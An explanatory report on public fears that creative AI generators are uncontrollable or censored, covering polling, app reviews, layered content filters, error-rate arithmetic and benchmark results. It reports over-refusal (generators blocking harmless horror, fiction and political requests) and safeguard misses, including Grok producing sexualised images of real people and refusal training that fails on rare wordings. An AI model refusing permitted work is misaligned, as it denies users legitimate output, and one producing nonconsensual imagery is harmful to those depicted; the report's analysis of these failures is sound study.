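# Creative AI systems: fears that they cannot be controlled and that they are censored

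## What people mean by uncontrollable and by censored

A generator is an AI system that makes text, images, video or music from a prompt, which is an instruction in words, sometimes with a picture or a sound attached. It returns a work in seconds or minutes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with that company's tools alone. People complain that nobody can control what generators produce, and that companies and governments censor what people may make with them.

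A man might give an image generator a photograph of a woman he saw on a train and ask for the same picture with her clothes off. A director planning a horror film might ask the same generator for a medieval battlefield at dusk, with severed limbs in the mud. Most people want the generator to refuse the man's request and allow the director's. The developer, the company that builds the generator and sets the rules for its use, has to tell the two apart automatically, because no human staff could look at 4 billion images a week, or more than 20 million an hour.

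Safeguards are the technical measures that do this sorting. They can fail through a miss, which lets forbidden material through, or a wrongful block, which stops permitted material. Both happen. In late December 2025, the chatbot Grok produced thousands of sexualised images of real people on X. Fiction writers, meanwhile, have complained that generators block violence in historical and fantasy stories, according to a University of Chicago account of research led by Lan Gao. If the same service gives the man on the train his picture but refuses the director, it has made both errors, and both of its critics are right.

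### From prompt to work

Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, the developer takes a very large number of captioned pictures, adds random noise to them, and adjusts the model until it can estimate the noise and subtract it. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise alone and removes a little at a time until a picture remains. The prompt steers each step. In the usual method, called classifier-free guidance, the model estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the software exaggerates the difference:

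estimate used = estimate without prompt + s × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

A larger s generally ties the picture more closely to the prompt and leaves less variety.

One prompt can give different pictures because the starting noise changes. A picture is a function of two inputs, x = G(p, z), where G is the generator, p the prompt and z the noise. The same generator, prompt, noise and settings produce the same picture, but ordinary services draw a new z for every request. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) gives the example of getting five different pictures of tulips by keeping the prompt and drawing five samples of noise.

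Yan, Zhai and colleagues (2025) report in *Determinism of Randomness* that changing the random seed, the number from which the computer produces the noise, can by itself make a large difference to composition, visual quality and faithfulness to the prompt. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* notes that some noise leads to pictures that match the prompt even under weak guidance, while other noise leads to pictures that drift away from it under strong guidance. This also matters for safety, since a prompt that gave a harmless picture with one seed may give a forbidden one with another.

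The output of text generators varies for a similar reason. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats.

Text and image systems have also become less separate. OpenAI built image generation into its language model GPT-4o in March 2025, as the *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes. A year later, the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) described a new mode that reasons about the request and can search the web while producing the final image. So the system may now do its own planning between reading the user's words and making the picture.

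### Who has a hand in the result

The user writes the prompt. The developer trains the model, writes the content rules (what users may not make) and runs the safeguards. A content platform, such as YouTube or X, publishes finished works under its own rules. App stores decide which generators people can install on their phones, and the state makes laws that bind all of them.

One service can fill two of these places at once. Grok, for example, makes images and publishes them in replies on X in a single step. There are also more places than these. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps the technologies behind nudification, the use of AI to make a real person appear undressed or sexualised without consent. Its 11 categories include training datasets, search engines, advertising platforms and payment firms. One audit it cites, by the news outlet Indicator,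 found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 nudification websites examined.

Companies that don't run an image generator can still influence what it produces. NBC News reported in April 2026, in a story that Ding and colleagues cite, that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes. Many people will welcome that, but an app store could also use the same threat against legal material, such as gore that a horror director wants to generate.

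### Four meanings of "uncontrollable"

People who call a generator uncontrollable may have any of these in mind:

1. The user cannot get the result they want.
2. The developer cannot guarantee what the system will not make.
3. Nobody can recall a model or a work once it is out.
4. The system pursues aims of its own.

The public dispute over creative generators is mainly about the lack of a guarantee and the impossibility of recall. People often mix in the other two meanings, which call for quite different remedies.

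Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026) studied users' control over image generators in *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*. They interviewed eight artists and hobbyists, surveyed 159 more, and then watched 17 people work through four image tasks, some with a short comic-style tutorial on how generators work and some by trial and error. Ten of the 17 said at the start that they understood how these tools work, but their explanations suggested otherwise. Five thought the generator searches the web and combines the pictures it finds, and another five thought it retrieves results from an existing collection.

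Several participants blamed themselves when a picture came out wrong. "It's all about the prompt", one said, and added that the AI had tried its best. Another rated himself "not confused" after a task in which his first few pictures lacked the cat they were meant to show, and admitted only in the interview that it had been a little confusing. People in this position have lost control of the result, but they blame their own wording and don't complain that the machine is uncontrollable.

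Explanation helped somewhat. Sixteen of the 17 participants said the tutorial made text-to-image generation easier to understand, and average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.91 with the tutorial and 3.36 without it. Because the sample is so small, Liu and colleagues treat the ratings as context for the interviews rather than as a measurement, which seems right. Four participants resisted the tutorial because they feared it would restrict their instincts. The research ran from summer 2024 to summer 2025, so it describes older tools than those now on sale.

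Better tools can give the user more control of some things and leave others to chance. *Couple to Control* (Jia, Shen and Wang, 2026) deals with the common case in which a user asks for several candidate pictures at once. Its method takes the k random noises that the pictures start from, subtracts their average from each one, and multiplies the results by √(k/(k−1)). Each noise still has the usual distribution on its own, but together they are as far apart as possible. On three versions of the open image model Stable Diffusion, this made the sets of pictures more varied without extra computation. The paper also proves that, for a fixed prompt and generator, the method does not change the pictures' expected average quality or their expected average fit to the prompt.

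This kind of control has legal consequences. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone "do not provide sufficient human control" to make the output copyrightable. According to Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*, its reasons included that models fill in gaps the prompt leaves and return different outputs for identical prompts. Skadden's *Copyright Office Publishes Report on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Materials* (2025) explains that fixing the seed did not change the Office's conclusion, because it gives only partial control and does not guarantee perfect consistency. The Office was judging the models of the time. Instruction-following has improved a good deal since, but a twenty-word prompt still cannot specify every detail of a picture.

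**The developer's guarantee.** People may also call a system uncontrollable when its developer cannot guarantee that it will never produce a forbidden image, even if the user asked for one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports a test with prompts designed to produce such images. For the stronger of two models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden image that a user would have seen. The last figure was 1.64% for the previous model, but the difference is not statistically significant.

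OpenAI warns that the test prompts are deliberately hard and do not reflect ordinary traffic, where nearly everyone asks for things like birthday cards and product shots. The 1.09% rate therefore should not be applied to all 4 billion images. Even if the true rate were one forbidden image in a million, that would still be 4,000 a week. A developer can measure the rate and reduce it, but a low average is little comfort to the woman on the train. The developer can't promise that the rate is zero, because it can't run every possible prompt with every possible draw of noise.

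A developer can change or switch off a generator that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. In April 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that depict real people. Users downloaded more than 5,000 of them and reposted them on Hugging Face, another hosting site, according to Ding and colleagues, who cite reporting by 404 Media. A developer also cannot recall a finished picture once somebody has saved a copy.

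One case on the other side is MrDeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes with over 650,000 users. It shut down in May 2025 after a supplier permanently withdrew an essential service and the site lost data. No model was recalled, and users presumably still have their files, but the shutdown seems to have done some good because they lost the place where they met, traded and taught each other. That benefit may not last, since MrDeepFakes had itself taken in many members of a Reddit forum that Reddit banned in 2018.

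Some people fear that an AI system will have **aims of its own**. This fear appears in science fiction and in a serious research literature, most of which concerns language models that act as agents by planning, using tools and carrying out long tasks. It is a poor fit for image models. The关 closest topic in OpenAI's system card is AI self-improvement, where OpenAI says it has no evidence of meaningful risk because image models cannot write and execute code in the way this would require. Self-improvement is different from having aims, so this argument covers only part of the worry. It also covers only the part of the system that draws. Where a language model plans the picture first, any view about the aims of language models applies to that stage. Still, someone who uses an image generator to make a fake nude of a stranger is pursuing a human aim, and the system's failure is that it produces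 the image.

### Three meanings of "censored"

In the oldest sense of the word, a state censors a work when it forbids it and punishes people for making or spreading it. Laws against insulting a king or criticising a government are the standard examples. A law against using AI to make fake nude pictures of strangers also forbids a kind of picture, but few people would call it censorship. So even in this sense, people who use the word are judging which prohibitions are legitimate.

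People also speak of censorship when a private company declines to make or carry a work. A developer's generator may refuse a request or evade it to the same effect, and a platform may take down a finished work. El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, discusses refusals under the heading of censorship and treats them as a question of who governs access. Others reply that a company has no duty to produce every picture requested, and that customers can try a competitor.

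A company may also restrict speech because a state pressures it through a threat, a request or a hint. This pressure can be hard to see from outside. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), by the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, approached it indirectly by testing whether the output of models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI reflects national laws against criticising leaders. The Associated Press' *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but declined to write one against the king of Thailand.

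The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* reports that, across all the models, the refusal rate for politically critical material was 34% for countries that enforce such laws and 14% for countries that do not. The requests came from an Australian internet address and went mostly to servers in the United States. The Board calls the possible result "censorship-by-proxy", whether or not it is deliberate, so the term covers more than state pressure. The figures show that refusals correlate with certain governments' laws, but not whether any government asked for them.

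Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the pattern censorship and discusses it alongside a US Federal Trade Commission proposal from the same month. The Commission worries that AI companies train models to slip "ideologically motivated distortions" into factual answers. If a developer rewrote its model's answers to satisfy the Commission, it too would be changing its generator's output under state pressure, whether the new answers were good or bad.

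People dispute which of these deserve to be called censorship, partly because they look alike to users. In the discussions that Gao's team analysed, users described explanations for blocked requests as generic, with little about what had gone wrong. When a director requests a battle scene and gets an error message, the cause may be a law, the company's taste, the company's fear of a regulator, or a safeguard that misclassified stage blood as real.

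## What surveys and user reviews show about the two fears

Most Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, and most also worry that governments could use rules about AI to silence critics. Nearly all of this polling is about AI in general or political speech. Pollsters have not asked whether an image generator should draw severed limbs for a horror director. App reviews come closer to that question, but the people who write them are an unusual group.

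### Fear of losing control

In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 US adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

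The respondents rated the priorities separately, so they could support human control without having to choose between them. About as many wanted the government to protect workers, and about half also rated technological innovation highly. The question did not define "human control." Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, talked to the reporters about the film *Terminator* and about self-driving trucks taking his job. Both concerns are very different from the use of image generators to make fake nude pictures of strangers.

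Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, reports that 73% of adults in a national poll were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The fear of people misusing AI fits creative generators better, since a person has to request a harmful image such as a fake nude. But the question was about harm to humanity, and respondents could easily have been thinking of weapons.

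Fake content also ranks high when polls list it as a possible concern. In a June 2026 poll of 1,033 registered voters by the communications firm Narrative Strategies, 59% picked misinformation, scams or fake content as a concern, and 46% picked humans losing control of powerful AI systems.

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 what effect AI will have over ten years on "Movies, music, and other creative arts" (*AI Topline*). *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 43% expected a negative effect and 22% a positive one. Adults under 30 were the most negative, at 53%, compared with 32% of those 65 and over. Heavy users of AI and non-users were equally likely to expect a negative effect, at 41% each, though heavy users were more often positive.

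A respondent could give the negative answer because she expects illustrators to lose work, films to be dull, or companies to ban much of what she likes, so we can't tell from this item which of the two fears she holds. In the Center's summer survey of 1,320 adults, which had a plainer question about rules, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much.

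### Fear of censorship

Fear of censorship is common, at least when a pollster asks about it directly, even though only 8% think there is too much regulation. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a US free-speech group, commissions a quarterly survey called the National Speech Index from the Polarization Research Lab at Dartmouth. The January 2026 edition sampled 1,000 Americans, with a margin of error of 3 points. FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026) reports that 72% were at least somewhat worried that laws limiting AI-made content could be used to silence people who criticise elected officials, including 41% who were "very" or "extremely" worried.

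FIRE has a stake in this result because it campaigns against laws of this kind, and it was tracking bills in 14 states that would criminalise some AI depictions of politicians. An academic lab ran the survey, which reduces the risk of bias, but the lab still asked people whether they worry about a bad outcome. Few people will say they aren't worried about politicians suppressing criticism. Quinnipiac's question about human survival has the same weakness, so the wording probably inflates the reported level of both fears.

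Concern is also lower when the example is less political. In the FIRE survey's closest question to creative work, 48% of respondents were "not very" or "not at all" concerned about the effect of AI legislation on comedians' ability to create parody.

People outside the United States seem quite willing to restrict particular kinds of content. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, surveyed 33 countries, and its executive director describes the results in FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*. In every country, fewer than half of respondents supported AI generating content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Support was lowest for deepfakes of politicians, at no more than 38% in any country. In every country but Taiwan, at least a plurality wanted governments and technology companies to regulate together.

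The director finds this alarming, because most democracies protect insults to flags and religions. He argues that the law should punish fraud and harassment committed with AI, and that blocking offensive material before anyone has made it gives control to companies and politicians. But some respondents may only have been expressing distaste. A person who dislikes flag-burning, or AI pictures of it, may still oppose a law against it. Still, the answers suggest that people's support for free expression in general doesn't reliably predict which pictures they would allow.

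### Holding both fears at once

The National Speech Index also allows a rough count of the people who hold both fears. Of its respondents, 72% were at least somewhat concerned about AI in everyday use, and 72% were at least somewhat concerned about the government regulating human-made expression that uses AI. Even if the two groups overlapped as little as possible, the share holding both concerns would be

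72% + 72% − 100% = 44%.

The true share lies between 44% and 72%, give or take sampling error. The same calculation gives no minimum overlap for the stronger answers. On the first question 41% were "very" or "extremely" concerned, and on the second 35% were. Those shares add up to less than 100%, so the two groups could be entirely different people.

FIRE's 2025 survey of voters, which the polling company Morning Consult conducted, shows how much depends on the form of the question. FIRE's *Voters want AI political speech protected* (2025) gives these results:

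- Asked to choose between protecting free speech and stopping deceptive content, voters preferred free speech by 47% to 37%.
- Asked about the law's main priority, 77% thought it should be preserving freedom of speech.
- Asked about misinformation, 74% thought protecting people from it was more important than protecting free speech.
- Asked which was the greater threat to elections, 60% chose AI-generated content over government regulation of it.

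The second and third answers are hard to reconcile, and if the pollsters asked everyone both questions, at least 51% of voters gave both answers. Perhaps many people agree with whatever good thing a pollster has just mentioned. An advocate for either side could quote one of these figures accurately and still give readers the wrong idea of public opinion. The forced choice is the most informative of the four because it makes people weigh one goal against the other, but it produced only a ten-point lead, with 16% choosing neither.

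Even that lead is not very firm. A May 2025 FIRE poll, cited in the Future of Free Speech director's essay, found a split of 47% to 41%. In that poll, 69% were at least moderately concerned that the government could turn AI rules against its critics, while FIRE's own essay reports that 81% worry about such misuse. FIRE's figure may be higher partly because it includes people who were only slightly concerned.

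Someone can also hold both fears consistently, by wanting AI to be strictly controlled but trusting nobody to do it. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 86% supported making those companies meet independent safety standards. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports this doubt among majorities of every age group and education level. To someone with both fears, a developer that fails to block a fake nude and an official who bans a cartoon of himself both show that the people in control of AI can't be trusted.

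### Whom people hold responsible

In March 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 US adults to rank four options by responsibility for harmful political content generated by AI systems. Only 12% ranked the platform where the content appeared as most responsible (*Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content*, Verasight, 2026).

That title overstates the result. Another 32% ranked the platform second, 34% third and 21% last, for an average position of about 2.6, compared with 2.5 for random answers. Most Americans think somebody else is more to blame than the platform, but a ranking can't show that they think it has no responsibility, because a respondent who held all four parties fully responsible would still have had to put one of them last.

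People are also unsure what the law requires of companies. The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains the government, so a private company does not violate it by declining to carry a post. *Free Speech Online* (Goldberg, 2026), a Florida State University brief, cites Annenberg surveys from 2021 to 2023 that asked how accurate it was to say that the amendment means Facebook must let all Americans express themselves freely on its pages. Fewer than half of respondents correctly called this inaccurate.

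Some people who tell pollsters that they fear censorship may therefore believe that a company's refusal already breaks the law. Goldberg found that people who answered more questions about the amendment correctly were much less likely to want its protections extended to social media. The causation behind this correlation could run either way, since people who dislike free-speech duties for companies may have more reason to learn that none exist.

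People who know the law can still disagree about whether companies should restrict speech. In a 2025 YouGov survey cited in the brief, 65% agreed that free speech does not oblige social media companies to amplify everyone's views, yet 48% agreed that the internet should be an uncensored free-speech zone, and 29% disagreed. Both questions concern social media or the internet. A generator's refusal is somewhat different because it leaves the author with only a prompt, while an author whose story is removed from a platform still has a copy.

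### What users complain about

App reviews come from people who have had a request refused or been shown an unwanted picture. In the 2026 revision of *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025), AlMulla, Assi and Hassan analysed 1,035,342 Google Play Store reviews of 171 apps. They used a language model to discard uninformative reviews, such as "I love it", find the main topics in each category of app, and assign each remaining review to one topic. When they checked samples by hand, the model's choice was right 91% of the time.

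Only 22,371 reviews, or 2%, fell under "Content Policy & Censorship", a topic that also covers privacy and the ownership of pictures. Complaints and comments about pricing were nearly seven times as common. But reviews about content policy averaged 2.4 stars out of five, compared with 4.2 for reviews about the AI features as a whole.

The 2% figure is uncertain. The topic appeared in only four of the nine app categories, so complaints about filters in the other five would have been counted under other topics. The classifier also errs on 9% of reviews, so it can miscount a topic this small. For the 59 apps found on Apple's App Store, the topic made up 5.5% of reviews, compared with 2.2% on Google Play.

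The researchers read a sample of reviews from this topic, content policy, to see what these users wanted. The sampling rule implies that they read only about 96 reviews. Of these, 23% (about 22 reviews) complained about limits on mature or violent stories, and 6% (about 6 reviews) complained that filters let too much through. If the sample is typical, about one review in 200 across the whole collection complains about such limits, and about one in 770 complains about weak filters.

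AlMulla and colleagues give a second breakdown, in which 10% of the concerns were about weak filtering, including images involving children that got past the filters. Among users who raised adult content, 67% found access too restricted. Some asked for a switch that would let adults turn the filter off, and one reported being blocked for typing "hi". Requests for looser rules have also grown faster than requests for stricter ones. Although the exact percentages are uncertain, the complaints fairly clearly lean towards too much restriction.

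Reviewers are a small part of the users, and they chose to write, so their reviews cannot establish that wrongful blocks are four times as common as misses or that the public wants weaker filters. In March 2026, a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 24% of Americans had used AI to create images and 28% to write something for them, while 27% volunteered that they had never used AI tools. The poll surveyed 1,397 adults, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

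More importantly, a wrongful block annoys the customer, who can leave a one-star review, while a miss often gives him what he asked for and hurts someone who may never have installed the app. The woman on the train does not review the generator used to undress her. If she complains, she will do so elsewhere, as people did to the US Federal Trade Commission about Grok. The Reddit discussions that Lan Gao's team studied also lean toward complaints about wrongful blocks, because blocked users wrote them.

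### What creative workers want

*Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 122,506 Reddit posts from 80 creative communities between April 2022 and February 2025. Practical questions about using AI tools dominated, and discussion of ethics and of what AI can do surged only around major events. The study was about how people learn about AI, so it doesn't measure how often users run into filters. But it suggests that anyone who reads these communities only during a scandal will get a distorted picture of them.

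Professionals also worry about controlling what strangers will make from their work. In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers. All 20 thought the use of generative AI in creative work needed better regulation, and all wanted payment if developers trained models on their work. Almost all wanted developers to ask first. They also wanted labels to distinguish AI-made work from human work, and some felt employers had left them out of the discussion.

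Some did not want credit because they preferred to keep their names off a system whose users could ask it for anything. One product designer said he would be furious if a far-right group made images with a model trained on his work, because he "wouldn't have any control over it". A stricter filter might protect these workers, even though it could also block the horror director.

The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts and the freelancing site Fiverr, and the average age was under 29, so creative workers in general may not be unanimous. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. One software engineer saw little point in a right to refuse, since his employer owned his code and could train on it anyway. A creative writer described a magazine that accepts no AI-generated material. She thought small magazines tend to be strict because their few volunteers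 don't have time to judge each case.

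## How a generator's filters work and why they make two kinds of error

An AI developer has too few people to judge each case, so it leaves most of the judging to software. A small magazine whose volunteers have no time to judge each story can refuse all AI-generated ones, but a developer that refused everything would have no product. The software acts at several points, from the choice of training data to the suspension of accounts, and it makes mistakes at all of them.

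### From training data to suspended accounts

Developers start filtering before anyone types a prompt. They use classifiers, programs that sort material into categories such as "sexual" or "violent", to remove some of the pictures and videos they have collected for training. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT Images 2.5, and also tried to reduce the amount of personal information in the data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the safety and performance summary for a video generator, reports that the company filtered its training videos for "compliance, safety, and quality metrics".

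Filtering the training data can't remove everything that a user could misuse. A model that has learned from ordinary pictures what faces and bodies look like may be able to combine them into a picture that nobody ever took. Filtering too heavily also harms legitimate work, since a model trained without pictures of wounds will probably draw a poor medieval battlefield. The horror director then gets a bad picture instead of an error message, so his case won't appear in a count of blocked requests.

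Next, developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) lists two common methods as safeguards. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers, and in reinforcement learning, it learns from feedback on its own answers.

A model can also learn to replace a forbidden picture with a permitted one. OpenAI trained the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 to do this. The generator's *System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test with 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. Not counting the filters, the ordinary mode produced a forbidden picture 22.0% of the time and the thinking mode 6.7% of the time. That is a large gain in safety, but if the director asks for severed limbs and receives a tidy field at dusk, the test counts the output as safe even though the model has effectively refused his request.

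Training of this kind doesn't carry over reliably from one wording to another. *Modal Aphasia*, a 2025 paper on models that handle both text and pictures, describes an experiment in which models were trained to refuse a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. The models usually refused when the prompt used the ordinary word for the stand-in, and never refused the permitted subjects. They refused much less often when the prompt used a rare expression for it. Results also varied between training runs, and a developer can't test every expression in the language.

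The developer therefore adds separate checks around the model. When a request reaches ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model checks it against OpenAI's content rules and refuses it if it breaks them. A second model, which OpenAI calls a monitor, then checks the text together with any attached image. *UniSAFE* (2026) distinguishes refusals by the system, which return an error message or nothing, from refusals by the model, which declines in words. In its tests, unsafe requests to the open-source models triggered neither kind of refusal.

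A prompt check can stop a request before the generator runs, but it has to predict the picture from the words. A crude filter might block "a head shot of the bride" because of the word "shot". The picture check examines the finished picture, and in OpenAI's test it caught more of the forbidden pictures. Of the 685 from the ordinary mode, the picture check caught 598 (87.3%) and the prompt check caught 529 (77.2%). Together they caught 658 (96.1%) and missed 27.

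If the two checks failed independently, about 20 pictures would have got past both (685 × 12.7% × 22.8% ≈ 20). 27 actually did, so the checks may miss some of the same kinds of picture. A second check would then help a little less than you would expect from multiplying the miss rates.

In thinking mode the two checks together caught only 87.5% of the forbidden pictures, perhaps because the training had already removed the easy cases. But there were far fewer to catch, and in both modes a forbidden picture got through in just under 1% of attempts.

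Video is harder to check. For Sora 2, a video generator released in September 2025, OpenAI scanned the frames, a transcript of the audio and a written description of the scene. A transcript records the words but not the voice, so it would do little to reveal an imitation of a real person's speech.

Runway, another developer of video generators, also has a timing problem. Most video models deliver a finished clip after a wait, but Runway's *Towards Instant Video Generation* (2026) describes work on streaming video while the user is still prompting. A check on the finished video would come too late, because the user would already have watched it. In September 2026 Runway announced a system that checks each frame as the model generates it and returns a decision in under half a second. According to gen-ai.news' *Moderation in Real Time* (2026), the system is fast enough to stop a frame before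 delivery and supplements Runway's existing safeguards.

Half a second is about 12 frames of film, so the check has to be quick and presumably can't use much computation. Theoretical work has found limits on what any filter can catch if it is weaker than the model it guards.

Checking frames one at a time can miss sexual or violent content because, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues observe in *VSG-Safe*, such content is often spread across several frames and the relations between the people and objects in them. One frame might show a raised hand and a later one a woman on the floor, with nothing forbidden in either. A live check also has to be made before the scene ends, when a knife on screen might be used to commit a murder or to slice onions.

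Finally, developers act against accounts. Runway's *Content Moderation System* warns businesses that build on its service that it will suspend an account with too many blocked requests. Looking at a whole account can resolve some doubts, since one photograph of a woman may be the user's own, but photographs of 20 different women on trains probably show strangers. However, wrongful blocks can add up to a wrongful suspension. A director who sends 500 prompts in a month, with 2% of them wrongly blocked, will have about ten blocks counted against him.

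Runway lets suspended users appeal by email, but few of the 14 generators whose policies Lan Gao's team examined explain how to appeal a moderation decision, according to the University of Chicago account. Runway also advises businesses to add their own moderation to avoid suspension. This gives businesses a reason to filter strictly, and their customers' requests then have to pass two sets of filters.

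### How the errors add up

The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that get past a filter, and the wrongful-block rate is the share of harmless requests that it stops. The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful. The base rate, which no filter can change, greatly affects how often a blocked user has done nothing wrong.

Let π be the base rate, s the share of harmful requests that the filter catches (so the miss rate is 1 − s), and f the wrongful-block rate. Of all requests, a share πs are harmful and blocked, and a share (1 − π)f are harmless and blocked. The share of blocked requests that were in fact harmful is therefore

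πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

Take an invented service that receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, are harmful. Its developer can choose between two filters:

| | Strict filter (s = 98%, f = 2%) | Lenient filter (s = 90%, f = 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 4,900 | 4,500 |
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 500 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 19,900 | 4,975 |
| Share of blocks that are wrongful | about 80% | about 53% |

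The strict filter correctly classifies 98% of both harmful and harmless requests, yet about four out of five people it blocks have asked for nothing wrong. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrongful blocks. If the developer tested the same filter on an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, only 2% of the blocks would be wrongful. The developer's satisfaction with the filter and its users' constant complaints could therefore both be justified.

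The strict filter catches 400 more harmful requests than the lenient one but also blocks 14,925 more harmless ones, which is about 37 wrongful blocks for each extra catch. Most people would probably accept that many wrongful blocks to stop a fake nude of a stranger, but hardly anyone would to stop a slightly too bloody sword fight. So a developer has good reason to be stricter about some categories than others.

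A classifier usually produces a score, and developers choose the score at which to block. OpenAI offers outside developers a free moderation model for text and images, and suggests using its results to filter content, send a request to a reviewer or act against an account. Human review of the middling scores would reduce both kinds of error, but it is slow and expensive. With billions of images a week, sending even one in a thousand to a person would mean millions of reviews.

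Chance adds further blocks, since an unlucky draw of starting noise can turn a harmless prompt into a forbidden picture. Suppose each picture has a 0.5% chance of breaking a rule and the user asks for four. The chance that at least one breaks a rule is

1 − 0.995⁴ ≈ 2%.

If the service withholds the whole set when one picture fails, a perfect output check would stop nearly 20,000 of the 995,000 harmless requests in the example, about as many as the strict filter's errors. The user never asked for the picture that broke a rule, so these blocks are wrongful if the filter was supposed to judge requests, but not if it was supposed to judge pictures.

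Longer videos are more likely to be wrongly blocked. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless frames, each independently of the others, it would flag at least one frame in about 21% of harmless clips. Neighbouring frames look nearly the same, so real errors would tend to cluster and affect fewer clips. Even so, an error rate that is acceptable for a single picture may be too high for a film.

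### What independent tests have found

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured both errors using pairs of prompts. They first took harmless but dangerous-sounding questions from a dataset for testing chatbots and had Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash turn them into requests for pictures. For example, a question about James Bond's driving licence number became a request for a picture of his motor vehicle record. The questions about violence and discrimination were too tame to set off a filter, so Gemini wrote new prompts on those topics.

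Gemini then discarded any prompts that it judged harmful. People checked 100 prompts per category and, in every category, confirmed that more than 92% of those Gemini had passed as harmless were harmless. The researchers kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused, so that the test would not be full of prompts that no generator would refuse. This left 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories. For the main test, they drew 200 from each category and had Gemini rewrite each one as a harmful request. After checking, 1,785 harmful prompts remained.

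They ran both sets through four image models, testing DALL-E 3 twice, once through OpenAI's interface for programmers and once inside ChatGPT. They counted the result of a harmful prompt as safe if the generator refused the prompt or produced a picture that at least two of three AI judges rated harmless.

| Generator | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts with a safe result |
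|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3, programmers' interface | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3, in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

Safety and wrongful refusal mostly rose together. Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between them, where 1 would mean the results had the same order on both measures. They call this a fundamental trade-off, which seems too strong, because DALL-E 3 in the programmers' interface refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and also gave safe results for more of the harmful ones. A developer with either of those two generators could apparently have improved on both measures.

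The two versions of DALL-E 3 look more like a true trade-off between the two kinds of error. Compared with the other version, the one in ChatGPT gave safe results for a higher share of harmful prompts, by 15 percentage points, but also refused a higher share of harmless ones, by 33 points. Cheng and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT used the same filters with stricter settings.

The errors also depended on the kind of filter. FLUX1.1 Pro, which checked finished pictures, refused 97.0% of the harmful prompts about violence but also 86.5% of the harmless ones, a serious problem for the horror director. It refused only 10.0% of the harmful prompts about people's privacy, perhaps because a private document can look like any other document in a picture.

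On illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro and DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused more harmless prompts than harmful ones. In one pair of prompts about smuggling heroin, the harmless one, which asked for a scene in a video game, was refused, while the harmful one, which asked for people in a dim warehouse marking routes on a map, was accepted. Many film directors would call the warehouse prompt harmless too. An error rate is accurate only if the prompts are labelled correctly, and reasonable people disagree about the label in cases like this.

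OVERT also gives some idea of how often harmless prompts produce harmful pictures by chance. The AI judges found harmful content for 5.4% to 10.8% of these prompts, depending on the generator. The prompts were borderline by design, so the rate for ordinary requests such as birthday cards must be far lower. For the same reason, the refusal rates in the table don't measure how often an ordinary user gets blocked.

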